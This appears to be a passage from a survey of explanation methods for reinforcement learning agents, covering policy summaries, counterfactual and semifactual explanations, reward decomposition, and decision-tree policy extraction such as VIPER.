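Huang and colleagues tested critical states in a highway simulator with two driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They recorded 10,000 time steps from each policy, kept the most critical 10% and sorted these into ten groups of similar states, using the activity of the network's last hidden layer. They then showed the most critical state from each group as a summary of the policy. The two policies had similar crash rates, one per 700 time steps and one per 640, but the less trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations. There were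 signs of this weakness in its summary, where two of the ten states were ones in which the choice of action did not really matter. All ten states for the better policy looked reasonable.

A viewer is also supposed to notice when the summary leaves out a critical state, for instance if a self-driving car's summary includes no red lights. This is much harder, as Huang and colleagues admit, because the viewer has to guess from a few examples what else the policy treats as critical. With only ten examples, a red light may be absent simply because another state in its group scored higher.

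### What importance scores miss

All these scores come from the agent's own outputs, which may be wrong. Amir and Amir point out that a poor agent might not recognise the states that people would consider important. Some of the partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied did not respond to ghosts at all. If such an agent assigns similar Q-values to every move when a ghost is close, HIGHLIGHTS will leave out the moments that would reveal the problem.

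The best-to-worst rule is especially prone to such errors. A trained agent rarely takes the action it considers worst, so the lowest Q-value is often the estimate based on the least experience. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. Other researchers avoid relying on the agent's Q-values by training a separate model to find the time steps that decide a game's outcome. Because Q-values depend on the opponent, a summary of games against one set of opponents may not show how the agent would perform against others.

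Summaries built from high-stakes moments can also hide routine faults. Sequeira and Gervasio trained an agent with unusually long sight to play Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river. The agent became so cautious about distant cars that it often failed to finish a level within the limit of 100 moves. In 2,000 test games, it lost 3,027 of its 4,326 lives by running out of moves, compared with 14 of 3,460 for a well-tuned agent. It lost one point for each wasted move and 200 for being hit by a car. A summary based on the best-to-worst gap would therefore probably show it skilfully dodging cars and leave out the hesitation that was its main weakness.

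The same rule could work well for another of their agents, which lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, twice the reward for a successful crossing. This agent never entered the river, and cars usually hit it when it turned back from the bank. Its Q-values for jumping in were extremely low, so the best-to-worst rule would select moments at the riverbank, where the fault was visible.

Sequeira and Gervasio's answer was to choose moments by several criteria, which they call interestingness elements:

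- **Frequency:** the situations the agent meets most often and least often.
- **Certainty:** the situations in which the agent nearly always takes the same action, and those in which its choices vary. The measure is entropy divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1.
- **Value:** local maxima and minima, meaning states whose estimated value is at least as high, or at least as low, as that of every state observed to follow them.
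- **Sequences:** the likely path from a local minimum to a local maximum, which shows how the agent gets out of trouble.

They calculated these from records of both training and testing, so the results could also flag situations the agent had found hard to learn. Clips with only good or only bad moments gave viewers false expectations of the agents. For the long-sighted agent, clips of uncertain moments gave the most accurate idea of where it spent its time.

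Counting visits works in this version of Frogger because the agent observes four features with six possible values each, which gives at most 1,296 combinations. An agent that plays from pixels may never see exactly the same screen twice. *IxDRL* (2023) extends the approach to neural agents, including one in a StarCraft II combat task. It groups whole games by patterns in these measures, which can separate the different challenges within a task, and uses Shapley values to estimate which features of the environment contribute most to unusual measurements.

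### Showing where two agents disagree

Someone choosing between two agents could watch a summary of each, but the summaries may be almost identical. Two good agents are likely to assign high importance to the same moments and act the same way in them, even if they differ elsewhere. If the summaries differ, they may show different situations, so the viewer cannot tell how one agent would have acted in the situations shown for the other.

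Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS algorithm instead looks for states where the two agents choose different actions. One agent, the leader, plays the game, and at every step the algorithm checks what the other would do. When they disagree, the second agent takes over for a few moves in a copy of the game. The algorithm records the result, returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the leader. The agents then swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up. The final clips show both agents' moves together.

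The algorithm chooses among the many disagreements by comparing where the two paths end. It first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, since one agent's numbers may be much larger than the other's. The value of an end state is the sum of the two agents' estimates, and the importance of a disagreement is the difference between the two end states' values. The importance is low if both paths lead to similar positions, as when one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right.

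For example, suppose the two agents value the end state of the leader's path at 0.9 and 0.8, and the end state of the other path at 0.4 and 0.3. The importance is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.0. If the agents instead disagree, and the leader values the two end states at 0.9 and 0.4 while the other agent values them at 0.4 and 0.9, both sums are 1.3 and the importance is zero.

The score therefore favours disagreements in which both agents' estimates rank the same outcome as better. This helps to find the stronger agent, but it can hide differences in priorities, such as one car favouring speed and another safety. Amitai and Amir give the choice between speed and safety as a reason for comparing agents. They tested other ways of scoring disagreements but used this one in their studies with participants.

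### Strategic states

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, look for intermediate goals, which they call strategic states. In their simplest example, an agent crosses a grid divided into four rooms, and the strategic states are the doorways. Their method has three steps:

1. Calculate how likely the agent is to move from one state to another under its policy, and use this to find the most likely path between every pair of states.
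2. Group states that are connected by likely paths. A state is also drawn towards a group if many of the paths leading out of that group pass through it. In the example, the groups roughly match the four rooms.
3. Within each group, choose states that lie on many outgoing paths, with a penalty for choosing states close to one another.

Luss and colleagues prove that the third step is submodular, meaning that each additional state contributes less as more are chosen. A simple search that repeatedly adds the best remaining state therefore gives good results. They argue that people can follow intermediate goals more easily than groups based on actions. In the four-room grid, for example, grouping all the states in which the agent moves up produces clusters scattered across the map.

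The calculation cannot be done for every state of a large game, so in large games the method covers only states within a certain number of moves of the current one. Luss and colleagues therefore call it a local explanation, although on a small grid it covers the whole policy. They also applied it to Pong and a small version of Pac-Man, where the likely paths depend on the opposing paddle or the ghosts as well as on the agent, so a different opponent could change which states are strategic.

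### Adding saliency maps to the clips

Clips show only what an agent does, and saliency maps show only what information it uses. Huber, Weitz and colleagues combined the two for agents playing Pac-Man. They adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to neural agents, used it to choose the clips, and overlaid the frames with saliency maps generated by a selective form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

To separate the effect of the choice of moments from that of the maps, they also made summaries from states the agent was likely to visit, and produced both types of summary with and without maps. The choice of moments clearly affected how well participants understood the agents, but adding maps made little difference in most cases. These were raw heat maps, so viewers had to interpret moving patches of colour while following the game.

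### Summaries written by language models

A written summary can directly state a pattern that the viewer of a video summary would have to notice. Researchers had produced short written descriptions of policies before large language models were in wide use. Saulières describes CAPS, a method that groups an agent's states, draws a graph of how the agent moves between the groups and describes each group in a sentence.

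*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to write the whole summary. Hand-written rules first convert the agent's games into text, turning each observation into a description of the objects in view and each action into a phrase such as "move forward". The model is then given the record of 50 games, a description of the task and instructions to summarise the agent's behaviour.

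Because the model's answers vary, the method generates ten summaries and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then ranks the summaries by their distance from the average and selects the one in the middle. Summaries very close to the average tend to be general, while those far from it contain more detail about particular situations.

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version of the work, added longer games. When the record is too long for the language model, the method summarises parts of it and then summarises the summaries. The tests covered seven agents in small grid worlds and two in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Six graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning wrote their own summaries after watching two minutes of video for each agent they assessed. With partial matches counted as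 half, the generated summaries covered 84% of the points the students made, and the students accepted 84% of the points in the generated summaries. All the students who assessed one grid-world agent rejected the claim that it frequently checked for walls.

This is good evidence that the summaries describe visible behaviour, but weaker evidence about the reasons for it. The students and the language model saw only the agent's actions, not its network. The model could also have taken claims from the task description that it should have drawn from the games. In one environment the agent has to open a red door before a blue one, and the summary says that the agent prioritises the red door to increase its reward. That motive is an inference, because the games show only the order in which the agent opens the doors.

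Two of the agents chose actions at random, which provides a check on the summaries. In the grid world, the summary correctly described the behaviour as unstructured. In Crafter, the summary reported repeated failures but attributed them to "a lack of strategic adaptation and learning from past failures", as though the agent had been trying to succeed. Participants in a separate study mostly preferred the written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, but were not significantly better at identifying an agent from them.

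*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* instead uses GPT-4 to explain a policy that is already written in symbols. GPT-4 can then base its explanation on the rule that produces the actions, though it may still describe the rule wrongly.

Admoni (2026) warns in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that the more abstract and fluent a summary is, the harder it is to check against the agent's behaviour. The 2025 paper proposed attaching clips to each pattern that the language model reports. Viewers could then confirm that the agent sometimes behaves as described, but they would need a count across many games to know whether it usually does.

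## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the action

Summaries show what an agent does but leave viewers to work out why. When people ask why, they often have an alternative action in mind. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Pac-Man, in which the agent does not take the shortest route to a pill in the top right corner. It may be avoiding a ghost or may have failed to recognise the route. In a second picture of the same scene without the ghost, the agent goes right, towards the pill, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

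The second picture is a counterfactual state, a state changed as little as possible so that the agent would choose a different action. The main argument for such explanations is that someone who asks "why this action and not that one?" wants to know which difference would have changed the choice, not everything that contributed to it, which would include every wall in the maze. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) cites evidence from the social sciences that people prefer explanations that compare alternatives and name only a few causes.

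Counterfactual states also provide information that saliency maps lack. A saliency map could mark the ghost, but not show which change to it would alter the action. A counterfactual state can also add an object. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Seaquest, in which the agent steers a submarine. The agent would have turned round and fired if a new enemy had appeared on the left. Blurring or deleting objects already on the screen could not reveal this. A counterfactual state is also easy to check, because anyone with access to the agent can give it the changed state and see what it does.

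### Finding the smallest change

Suppose an agent with policy π takes action a in state s. A counterfactual state s′ for another action a′ is the solution to a search problem:

minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′

Here d measures the distance between two states. Researchers call the result valid if the agent chooses a′ in the changed state. They also measure proximity, which is how close the two states are, and sparsity, which is how few features differ.

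This definition is not enough for agents that play from pixels, because a useful counterfactual state must also be realistic. The smallest change that flips a network's output may be too faint to see, as Olson and colleagues point out, or it may produce a picture that the game could never show.

Simpler methods have trouble producing a counterfactual frame that is both realistic and close to the original. An existing method for classifiers, which edits pixels directly, either left Atari frames unchanged or covered them in snow-like specks. According to *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019), methods that swap regions between two images or fill them in easily break the rules of a game. Olson's team also searched 25 million recorded frames for the nearest one in which the agent took another action. This always returned a real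 frame, but sometimes one with many more or fewer enemies, or one from after the game had restarted.

### Redrawing the frame

Olson and colleagues therefore trained networks to draw new frames. Their method needs access to the inside of the agent's network and has six steps:

1. Let the trained agent play for 25 million steps, with a fifth of its actions chosen at random for variety. Record each frame and the agent's action probabilities.
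2. Train an encoder to compress each frame into 16 numbers, and a generator to redraw the frame from those numbers and the action probabilities. The training penalises the squared difference between the original and the redrawn frame.
3. Remove information about the action from the 16 numbers. Otherwise the generator could redraw the frame from them alone and ignore the action probabilities. A third network, the discriminator, learns to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers, while the encoder learns to make those predictions as uncertain as possible.
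4. Smooth the agent's own internal representation. The agent's second-to-last layer turns each frame into 256 numbers, and its last layer turns these into action probabilities. Many combinations of 256 numbers match no real situation. Another pair of networks, a Wasserstein autoencoder, therefore learns to compress them into 128 numbers and back, in a way that keeps similar situations close together and leaves fewer gaps.
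5. Search this smoothed space for a nearby point at which the agent prefers the other action.
6. Convert that point into action probabilities and pass them to the generator, along with the original frame's 16 numbers. The generator draws the counterfactual state.

The search in step 5 starts from the current frame's point z₀ and moves gradually towards a point z that minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′))

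where p(a′) is the probability of the desired action at z. The first term keeps the search close to the start. The second rewards a higher probability of a′. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the second term falls from −0.11 to −2.30, which can outweigh a moderate increase in distance.

The idea behind step 3 comes from networks that edit photographs. One of them stored a flower's shape and background separately from its colour, so it could redraw the same flower in a different colour. Olson and colleagues' method does the same with the action in place of the colour.

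The search passes only the new action probabilities to the generator, which has learned from recorded play what frames with such probabilities look like. This is a weakness, because the generator may change an object that tends to be present when the agent takes a certain action, even if the agent does not respond to that object.

### Successes and failures of the redrawn frames

Some of the results are easy to understand. In Q*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its cubes, the agent would have moved up and to the left if the cube to its upper right had already changed colour. In Crazy Climber, the agent would have climbed if the enemy above it had been gone.

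The most informative test used a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. In this agent's counterfactual states, the ship never moved, which correctly showed that the ship's position did not affect the agent's decisions. As with the hint-pixel agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained, the researchers knew in advance what a correct explanation should show. Most participants in their study could identify the flawed agent from these images.

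Other frames were plainly wrong. One counterfactual state for Seaquest contained two submarines, although the game has only one and no training frame showed two. The generator had apparently drawn the submarine both where it was and where it would need to be. Small objects such as shots sometimes disappeared, because they cover so few pixels that omitting them barely raises the training penalty. Olson and colleagues reduced this problem by ignoring very small errors in the background, but they warn that it could still matter in a game like Pong, where the ball is tiny.

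The size of the change depends on a setting that controls how strongly training removes action information from the 16 numbers. If the setting is too low, the changes are almost invisible, and if it is too high, the frames become distorted. The size also depends on the alternative action. Many alternatives produced no visible change, so for each frame in their study the researchers chose the action that required the largest change in the smoothed space, although each picture was still meant to show a small change for its action.

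### Counterfactual states as image translation

Huber and colleagues replaced this design with a simpler one based on image-translation networks, which can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while leaving the background unchanged. They sorted game frames into groups by the action the agent takes in them, then trained such a network to translate a frame from one group into another. In Pac-Man, for example, the network learns to turn a frame in which the agent chooses to go left into one in which it would go right.

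They use an existing design called StarGAN, which can translate between more than two groups. A generator receives a frame and a target action and draws a new frame. A discriminator learns to tell real frames from generated ones and to predict which action the agent would take. Training gives the generator three aims:

- The new frame should look real to the discriminator.
- The discriminator should predict the target action for it.
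- Translating the frame back to the original action should restore the original picture, which discourages unnecessary changes.

The method needs only the agent's choices, not access to its network. Trained agents visit the same states repeatedly and use some actions far more than others, so Huber and colleagues removed duplicates from the training data and balanced the number of frames per action. Without these cleaning steps, validity for one Pac-Man agent fell from 59% to 45%.

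The table shows how often the agent took the target action when it received the generated frame.

| Agent | Huber and colleagues | Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, normal reward | 59% | 28% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded only for power pills | 49% | 20% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 46% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% |
| Space Invaders, own ship hidden | 53% | 17% |

The newer method is clearly better, but 30% to 54% of its explanations are still false, because the agent would not take the stated action. The discriminator only approximates the agent, so a frame can pass the discriminator without changing the agent's choice. The test may also be slightly unfair. These agents receive four consecutive frames so that they can detect movement, but the generator produces only one. Huber and colleagues copied that frame four times, so the agent received a scene in which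 nothing moved.

With five or six possible actions, random guessing would succeed about 17% to 20% of the time, so the older method did little better than chance for most of these agents. It could still expose the agent with the hidden ship, which Huber and colleagues think is because the method leaves irrelevant objects unchanged. Its frames may therefore be better evidence of what an agent ignores than of what would change its action.

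Both methods can give users frames on which the agent does not take the claimed action. Since the agent is available, a program could run it on every generated frame and discard those that fail this test. This would leave some questions unanswered but remove explanations that are known to be wrong.

### States that play can reach

Even a valid and realistic counterfactual state can be a poor explanation. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that researchers took their definition of closeness between states from work on classifiers, which treat each input independently. In a game, each state follows from earlier ones, so two states can look almost identical but be many moves apart. Their example is a chess position in which moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move. It resembles the original position, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other.

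A small invented combat game shows the difference. Health is always a whole number, and the agent attacks only if its health exceeds the enemy's by more than 1. Both currently have a health of 5, so the agent does not attack. The table shows the three nearest states in which it would.

| Changed state | Total change in health points | Straight-line distance | Reachable without healing |
|---|---|---|---|
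| Own health 7, enemy's 5 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Own health 6, enemy's 4 | 2 | 1.41 | No |
| Own health 5, enemy's 3 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

By total change, all three states are equally close. By straight-line distance, the second is closest, even though it changes two features instead of one. But neither measure includes whether the agent can reach a state from the current one. If the game has no healing, the agent's health can never rise, so only the third state is reachable.

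The unreachable states are still informative, because comparing all three shows that the agent responds to the difference between the two health values, which no single state would reveal. If the goal is to understand the agent's rule, whether a state is reachable may therefore matter less than whether the agent's response to it is typical of its behaviour. But only the third state is useful for knowing when the agent will attack in the current game.

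Gajcin and Dusparic also think explanations should cover more than features of the state. An autonomous taxi may take a longer route because its current goal is to collect another passenger, so the useful counterfactual would change the goal. A user may also want to know why the agent followed one plan instead of another, not why it took a single action. Explanations that refer to goals are straightforward when the agent receives its goal as an input. For a network trained only to win, researchers would first have to find out whether it represents anything like a goal.

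### RACCER

In a follow-up, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search for a sequence of actions that leads to the counterfactual state instead of editing the state directly. They score each sequence by three costs, each between 0 and 1:

- Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence, scaled to this range.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that the agent would take each action. This is narrower than faithfulness, since it concerns only how typical the route is of the agent.
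- Stochastic uncertainty is the share of simulated repeats in which the agent does not choose the desired action at the end. It matters when actions have random results.

The second cost solves a problem in the combat game. The enemy's health could fall to 3 if the agent attacked twice, but the agent does not attack in this position. A reader would learn little about its behaviour from being told that it would attack if it had already attacked. Suppose instead that the agent could retreat three times and lead the enemy into a trap. The calculation below assumes that the agent takes each attack with probability 0.1 and each retreat with probability 0.8, sequences have at most 20 actions, and the three costs have equal weight.

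| Route | Reachability | Fidelity | Uncertainty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack twice | 2/20 = 0.10 | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| Retreat three times | 3/20 = 0.15 | 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

The uncertainty is higher for the attacks because the enemy may strike back and lower the agent's own health. The retreat is longer but has the lower total, so it provides the better explanation: the agent would attack once the trap had weakened the enemy. (RACCER calculates the probabilities by applying softmax to the Q-values, so even an action that the agent never chooses has a probability above zero.)

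To find such routes, RACCER builds a tree of possible futures from the current state. In each round it expands one branch, favouring those with low costs but also trying ones it has rarely explored. After 300 rounds, it returns the lowest-cost state in which the agent would take the desired action.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with Huber and colleagues' image-translation method in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent tries to shoot a dragon while trees and walls block its line of fire. In the other, it crosses a partly frozen lake where its moves sometimes fail. RACCER's counterfactual states were all valid because it discards invalid ones, whereas 58% and 46% of the image-translation method's were valid. RACCER also did much better on the three costs, but this is weak evidence in its favour because it searches for states with low costs and the other method does not. The image-translation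 method was also built for pictures, not small grids.

RACCER's main disadvantage is that it often finds nothing. It produced a counterfactual state in 75% of cases in the dragon game and 81% on the lake, while the other method always produced one. Most of the failures were reasonable, because a well-trained agent would never take the requested action in 80 of the 123 failures in the dragon game and 72 of the 77 on the lake. For example, if the dragon is at the far right of the grid, the agent never needs to go left. With a partly trained agent on the lake, RACCER produced a counterfactual state in only 44% of cases.

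The method needs the agent's Q-values and a simulator that it can reset to any earlier state. In a game with an opponent, it would also have to simulate the opponent's moves, so the reachable states could change with the opponent.

### Looking back as well as ahead

RACCER searches only the future, but people often explain events by what could have happened earlier. In the combat game, the agent cannot get from the current state to the one where its health is 7, but it could have reached that state by avoiding two earlier hits. The doctoral thesis *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) therefore adds RACCER-Rewind, which explores alternative pasts, alongside RACCER-Advance, which searches ahead. Both replace the tree with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a set of candidate action sequences and gradually improves them.

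The thesis also distinguishes explaining an agent from correcting it. After a self-driving car crashes, it may be true and useful to say that driving more slowly would have prevented the crash, but this does not explain why the agent drove so fast. It may have misjudged the distance to the next car or expected that car to speed up. The 2022 survey was less strict. It suggested that a StarCraft system could tell the user to build an army first as an explanation of why it had not attacked. That advice explains the agent's choice only if the agent would attack once it had an army.

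These methods remain difficult to use in large environments. Gajcin tested them on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme, in which an agent moves bicycles between stations. The methods produced more realistic explanations than the alternatives, but the large number of possible actions caused difficulties. The same problem would arise in StarCraft II, where a player commands many units.

### Semifactuals: what would not have changed the action

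A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the agent's decision, whereas a semifactual describes one that would not have, usually in the form "even if". In the combat game, the agent would not have attacked even if the enemy's health had been 4, but it would have attacked if the health had been 3. Together, the two explanations show that the agent's decision changes between 4 and 3.

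A good semifactual differs as much as possible from the original state, because a surprising difference makes a stronger argument. Knowing that the agent would still hold back at an enemy health of 4 is more informative than knowing it would at 6. But very large differences can be irrelevant, so Gajcin also requires the state to be plausible and recent enough to bear on the decision.

*Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) presents the first methods for generating semifactuals for agents. As with RACCER, there is one method for each direction in time. SGRL-Advance searches the agent's possible futures, and SGRL-Rewind searches its possible pasts. Gajcin illustrates the two directions with an agent that looks after a tomato plant. The backward explanation is that more rain would not have made the fruit heavier. The forward one is that more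 watering will not make it heavier either, which concerns something the grower can control.

No earlier method generated semifactuals for agents, so the researchers adapted S-GEN, a method for classifiers, as a comparison. According to the thesis, the new methods produced more realistic and more varied semifactuals, but they did not significantly improve people's understanding of the agent. One possible reason is that a single semifactual rules out only one explanation. A viewer who learns that the enemy's health could have been 4 without changing the agent's action still does not know what would have made the agent attack.

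### Comparing the consequences of two actions

Counterfactual states show a changed situation in which the same policy would choose a different action. Contrastive methods instead compare what would follow from two different actions in the same situation. For example, a contrastive explanation of why an agent did not attack describes what it would gain or lose by attacking, rather than a situation in which it would attack.

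One such method, reward decomposition, splits the reward into parts that people can understand. As Gajcin and Dusparic describe it, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) train an agent to estimate a separate Q-value for each type of reward. The ordinary Q-value is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

where c stands for a type of reward. Subtracting the parts for one action from the parts for another shows where the preference comes from. Suppose a combat agent prefers retreating to attacking, with these estimates:

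| Type of reward | Retreat | Attack | Advantage of retreating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the enemy | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Damage to the agent | −2 | −9 | +7 |
| Winning the game | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | +3 |

The agent retreats mainly to avoid damage, even though this means doing less damage to the enemy. To avoid overwhelming users, Juozapaitis and colleagues show only the critical reasons for and against an action. Here, the 7 points saved by avoiding damage already outweigh the 5 points lost by doing less damage to the enemy, so the explanation could leave out the difference in the chance of winning.

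There is good reason to think these numbers are faithful, because the agent adds them up to choose its action. However, they do not show which features of the state produced them, and the estimates may be wrong. The agent has to learn this way from the start, so the method cannot explain an existing agent with a single Q-value per action. It also helps little when the only reward is for winning or losing, as in the pursuit game, because there is little to decompose.

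Another approach simulates both the agent's policy and the alternative that the user asked about. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) first translate states into concepts such as "in a trap" or "near a forest", which people have to define by hand. Their method follows the agent's policy for a set number of steps, then returns to the starting point and follows the alternative. It lists the outcomes that occur on only one of the two paths. If the agent's path leads past a forest to the goal and the other leads through a trap to the goal, the explanation mentions the forest and the trap but not the goal.

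Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) instead explain actions using a causal model of the game, and they tested these explanations in StarCraft II. The model is a diagram in which arrows show how one feature of the game affects another. Each arrow has an action and an equation for the size of the effect. People draw the diagram, and the method estimates the equations from recorded play. To explain why the agent took one action and not another, the method follows the arrows from each action to the reward and compares the two chains, keeping only the first and last links of each. For example, if more workers lead to more barracks, then to more soldiers, then to more destroyed enemy units and finally to victory, the explanation would leave out the soldiers.

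Such a chain may correctly explain why an action is good in the game without explaining why the agent chose it. The diagram represents the game and contains nothing from inside the agent's network, so two agents that built barracks for different reasons could receive the same explanation. The sentences that Ehsan and colleagues generated for Frogger had the same problem. Simulated outcomes have a milder version of it. They show what the agent's policy leads to, but an agent trained by trial and error may never have predicted them.

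Contrastive explanations can also compare two agents. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) look for differences in priorities, which the DISAGREEMENTS algorithm can hide. They keep a disagreement only if both agents are confident in their choices, value the current state similarly, and value the results of their two paths similarly after a few steps. A disagreement that meets all three conditions probably does not come from one agent being less skilled. The method then describes how the agents' preferred states differ, for instance that a cautious driving agent prefers lower speeds.

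Comparing future outcomes requires predicting what would follow from the action the agent did not take. If no simulator is available, a learned model of the environment could make the prediction, but its errors would carry over into the explanation. In a game against an opponent, any prediction also has to assume how the opponent would respond.

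## Readable policies and the study of the network's insides

Researchers produce saliency maps, clips and counterfactual states after training an agent, and these leave the network as opaque as before. Some researchers would instead replace the network with a policy that a person can read, such as a decision tree. Others try to find out what the network computes by recording and then changing its internal activity.

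### The argument against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued for readable models in fields such as medicine and criminal justice. An explanation of a black box is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation could replace the original, so any imitation that people keep alongside the original must be wrong in some cases, and users cannot tell which. For example, an imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time gives a wrong account in one case out of ten.

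An imitation can closely match a model's predictions and still rely on different information. Suppose a program uses age and criminal history to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model that uses race could make nearly the same predictions. Someone using it to explain the program would wrongly conclude that the program uses race too. Rudin thinks journalists may have made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial program used in US courts, and proposes calling such imitations summaries of a model's predictions instead of explanations.

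Rudin calls the usual objection to readable models, that they perform worse, a myth, at least for data whose features already mean something. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats Rudin's proposal that anyone who wants to use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives should first prove that no readable model is about as accurate.

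This evidence comes from models that make single predictions. It applies best to agents that receive readings such as distance and speed, as in simulated air combat. For agents that play from pixels, someone first has to turn the screen into meaningful features.

### Turning a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. The chaser's tree might first ask whether the runner is to its right, then whether the wall is in the way, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which names an action. Good trees are hard to learn by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a network first and use it as a teacher. Their algorithm, VIPER, has five steps:

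1. Let the teacher play some games, and record each state with the action the teacher takes.
2. Give each state a weight according to how costly a mistake there could be. Draw a new training set in which states with high weights appear more often.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the teacher's actions on this set.
4. Let the tree play, and label every state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken.
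5. Add these states to the data and repeat from step 2. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best.

Step 4 comes from an earlier algorithm, DAgger. A tree trained only on the teacher's games would not learn to recover from its own mistakes, because the teacher rarely reaches the situations that those mistakes lead to.

The weight in step 2 is

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

where both values are the teacher's. If the teacher always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the best-to-worst gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. VIPER would therefore draw Pac-Man's ghost junction, with a gap of 60, 12 times as often as the pellet junction, with a gap of 5, even though confusing the ghost junction's two safe exits would cost almost nothing.

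In Atari Pong, the teacher was a network that played from pixels and won every game 21–0. VIPER's tree instead received a short list of measurements, such as the position and speed of the ball and paddle. It also scored a perfect 21 with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together), while unweighted DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. VIPER needed only 127 nodes to score 20.

Later work disputes how much the weighting helps. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that weighted and unweighted trees of equal size did about equally well on the original Atari Pong, and attributes the earlier result to Bastani and colleagues' own version of the game. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) agrees that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's, but shows that they do not balance size and performance optimally.

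### Proving what a tree will do

Bastani and colleagues chose trees mainly because a computer can check them. A tree's action changes only where an input crosses one of its thresholds, so a program can calculate exactly how far each input can move before the action changes. This is the distance to the nearest counterfactual state, which the image generators in the previous section could only approximate. The calculation took under three seconds per state for the Pong tree. For a neural network trained on the same measurements, it took 12 seconds to 11 minutes for four states and had not finished after an hour for a fifth.

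They also tried to prove that a policy never loses. Atari's rules were not available in a form they could analyse, so they built a simpler Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test games, but the proof failed because the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball when it started near the edge of the screen. The researchers found the faulty region and added one check at the top of the tree to handle it. They then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

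The original network did not lose in that position, so the mistake was new in the copy, and 50 perfect games had not revealed it. Nobody could rule out other losing positions in the original network. Copying a policy can introduce a serious error in a rare situation, but the copy's simple form made it possible to find and correct this one. If a real opponent had replaced the wall, the proof would also have needed a complete description of how that opponent could move.

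### Trees for teams

VIPER trains one tree for one agent. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to games with several agents. The simplest approach is to train each tree separately while the other agents keep their networks. This works badly when teammates must coordinate, because a small tree cannot copy everything its network does, and no tree is trained to account for what its teammates' trees fail to copy.

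MAVIPER instead grows a team's trees together, one level at a time. Before adding a question to one tree, it predicts what the teammates' finished trees would do in each recorded state, then discards states in which too few of the trees would match their teachers. It also changes the weights, which now measure how much an agent would lose by taking its worst action, averaged over the actions that agents outside the team might take.

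One test game has two defenders, two targets and an adversary that does not know which target is real. The defenders succeed by covering both targets. The researchers limited the decision trees to four levels of questions and tested them against opponents produced by five training methods. MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in 77% of games, compared with 33% for defenders trained separately.

The researchers could also see why by looking at which features the trees used. Each MAVIPER defender mostly used information about a different target, whereas the separately trained defenders both concentrated on the real one. This left the decoy uncovered and made it easier for the adversary to guess which target was real.

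A single decision tree six levels deep, playing alongside networks, kept at least 75% of the original performance in most settings. But the games are small and last 25 moves, and none of the opponents was an adversarial policy trained to exploit the trees.

### When the tree only explains

When a tree replaces the network, the tree is the agent, so reading it correctly gives a faithful account of what the agent does. Rudin's objection applies when the network still controls the agent and the tree, called a surrogate, is used only to explain the network.

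In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) built surrogate models of agents in 13 Atari games. Their program groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into objects and records each object's position and speed. A decision tree then learns to predict the agent's action from these features. It correctly predicted from 74% of actions in Boxing to 99% in Kung Fu Master.

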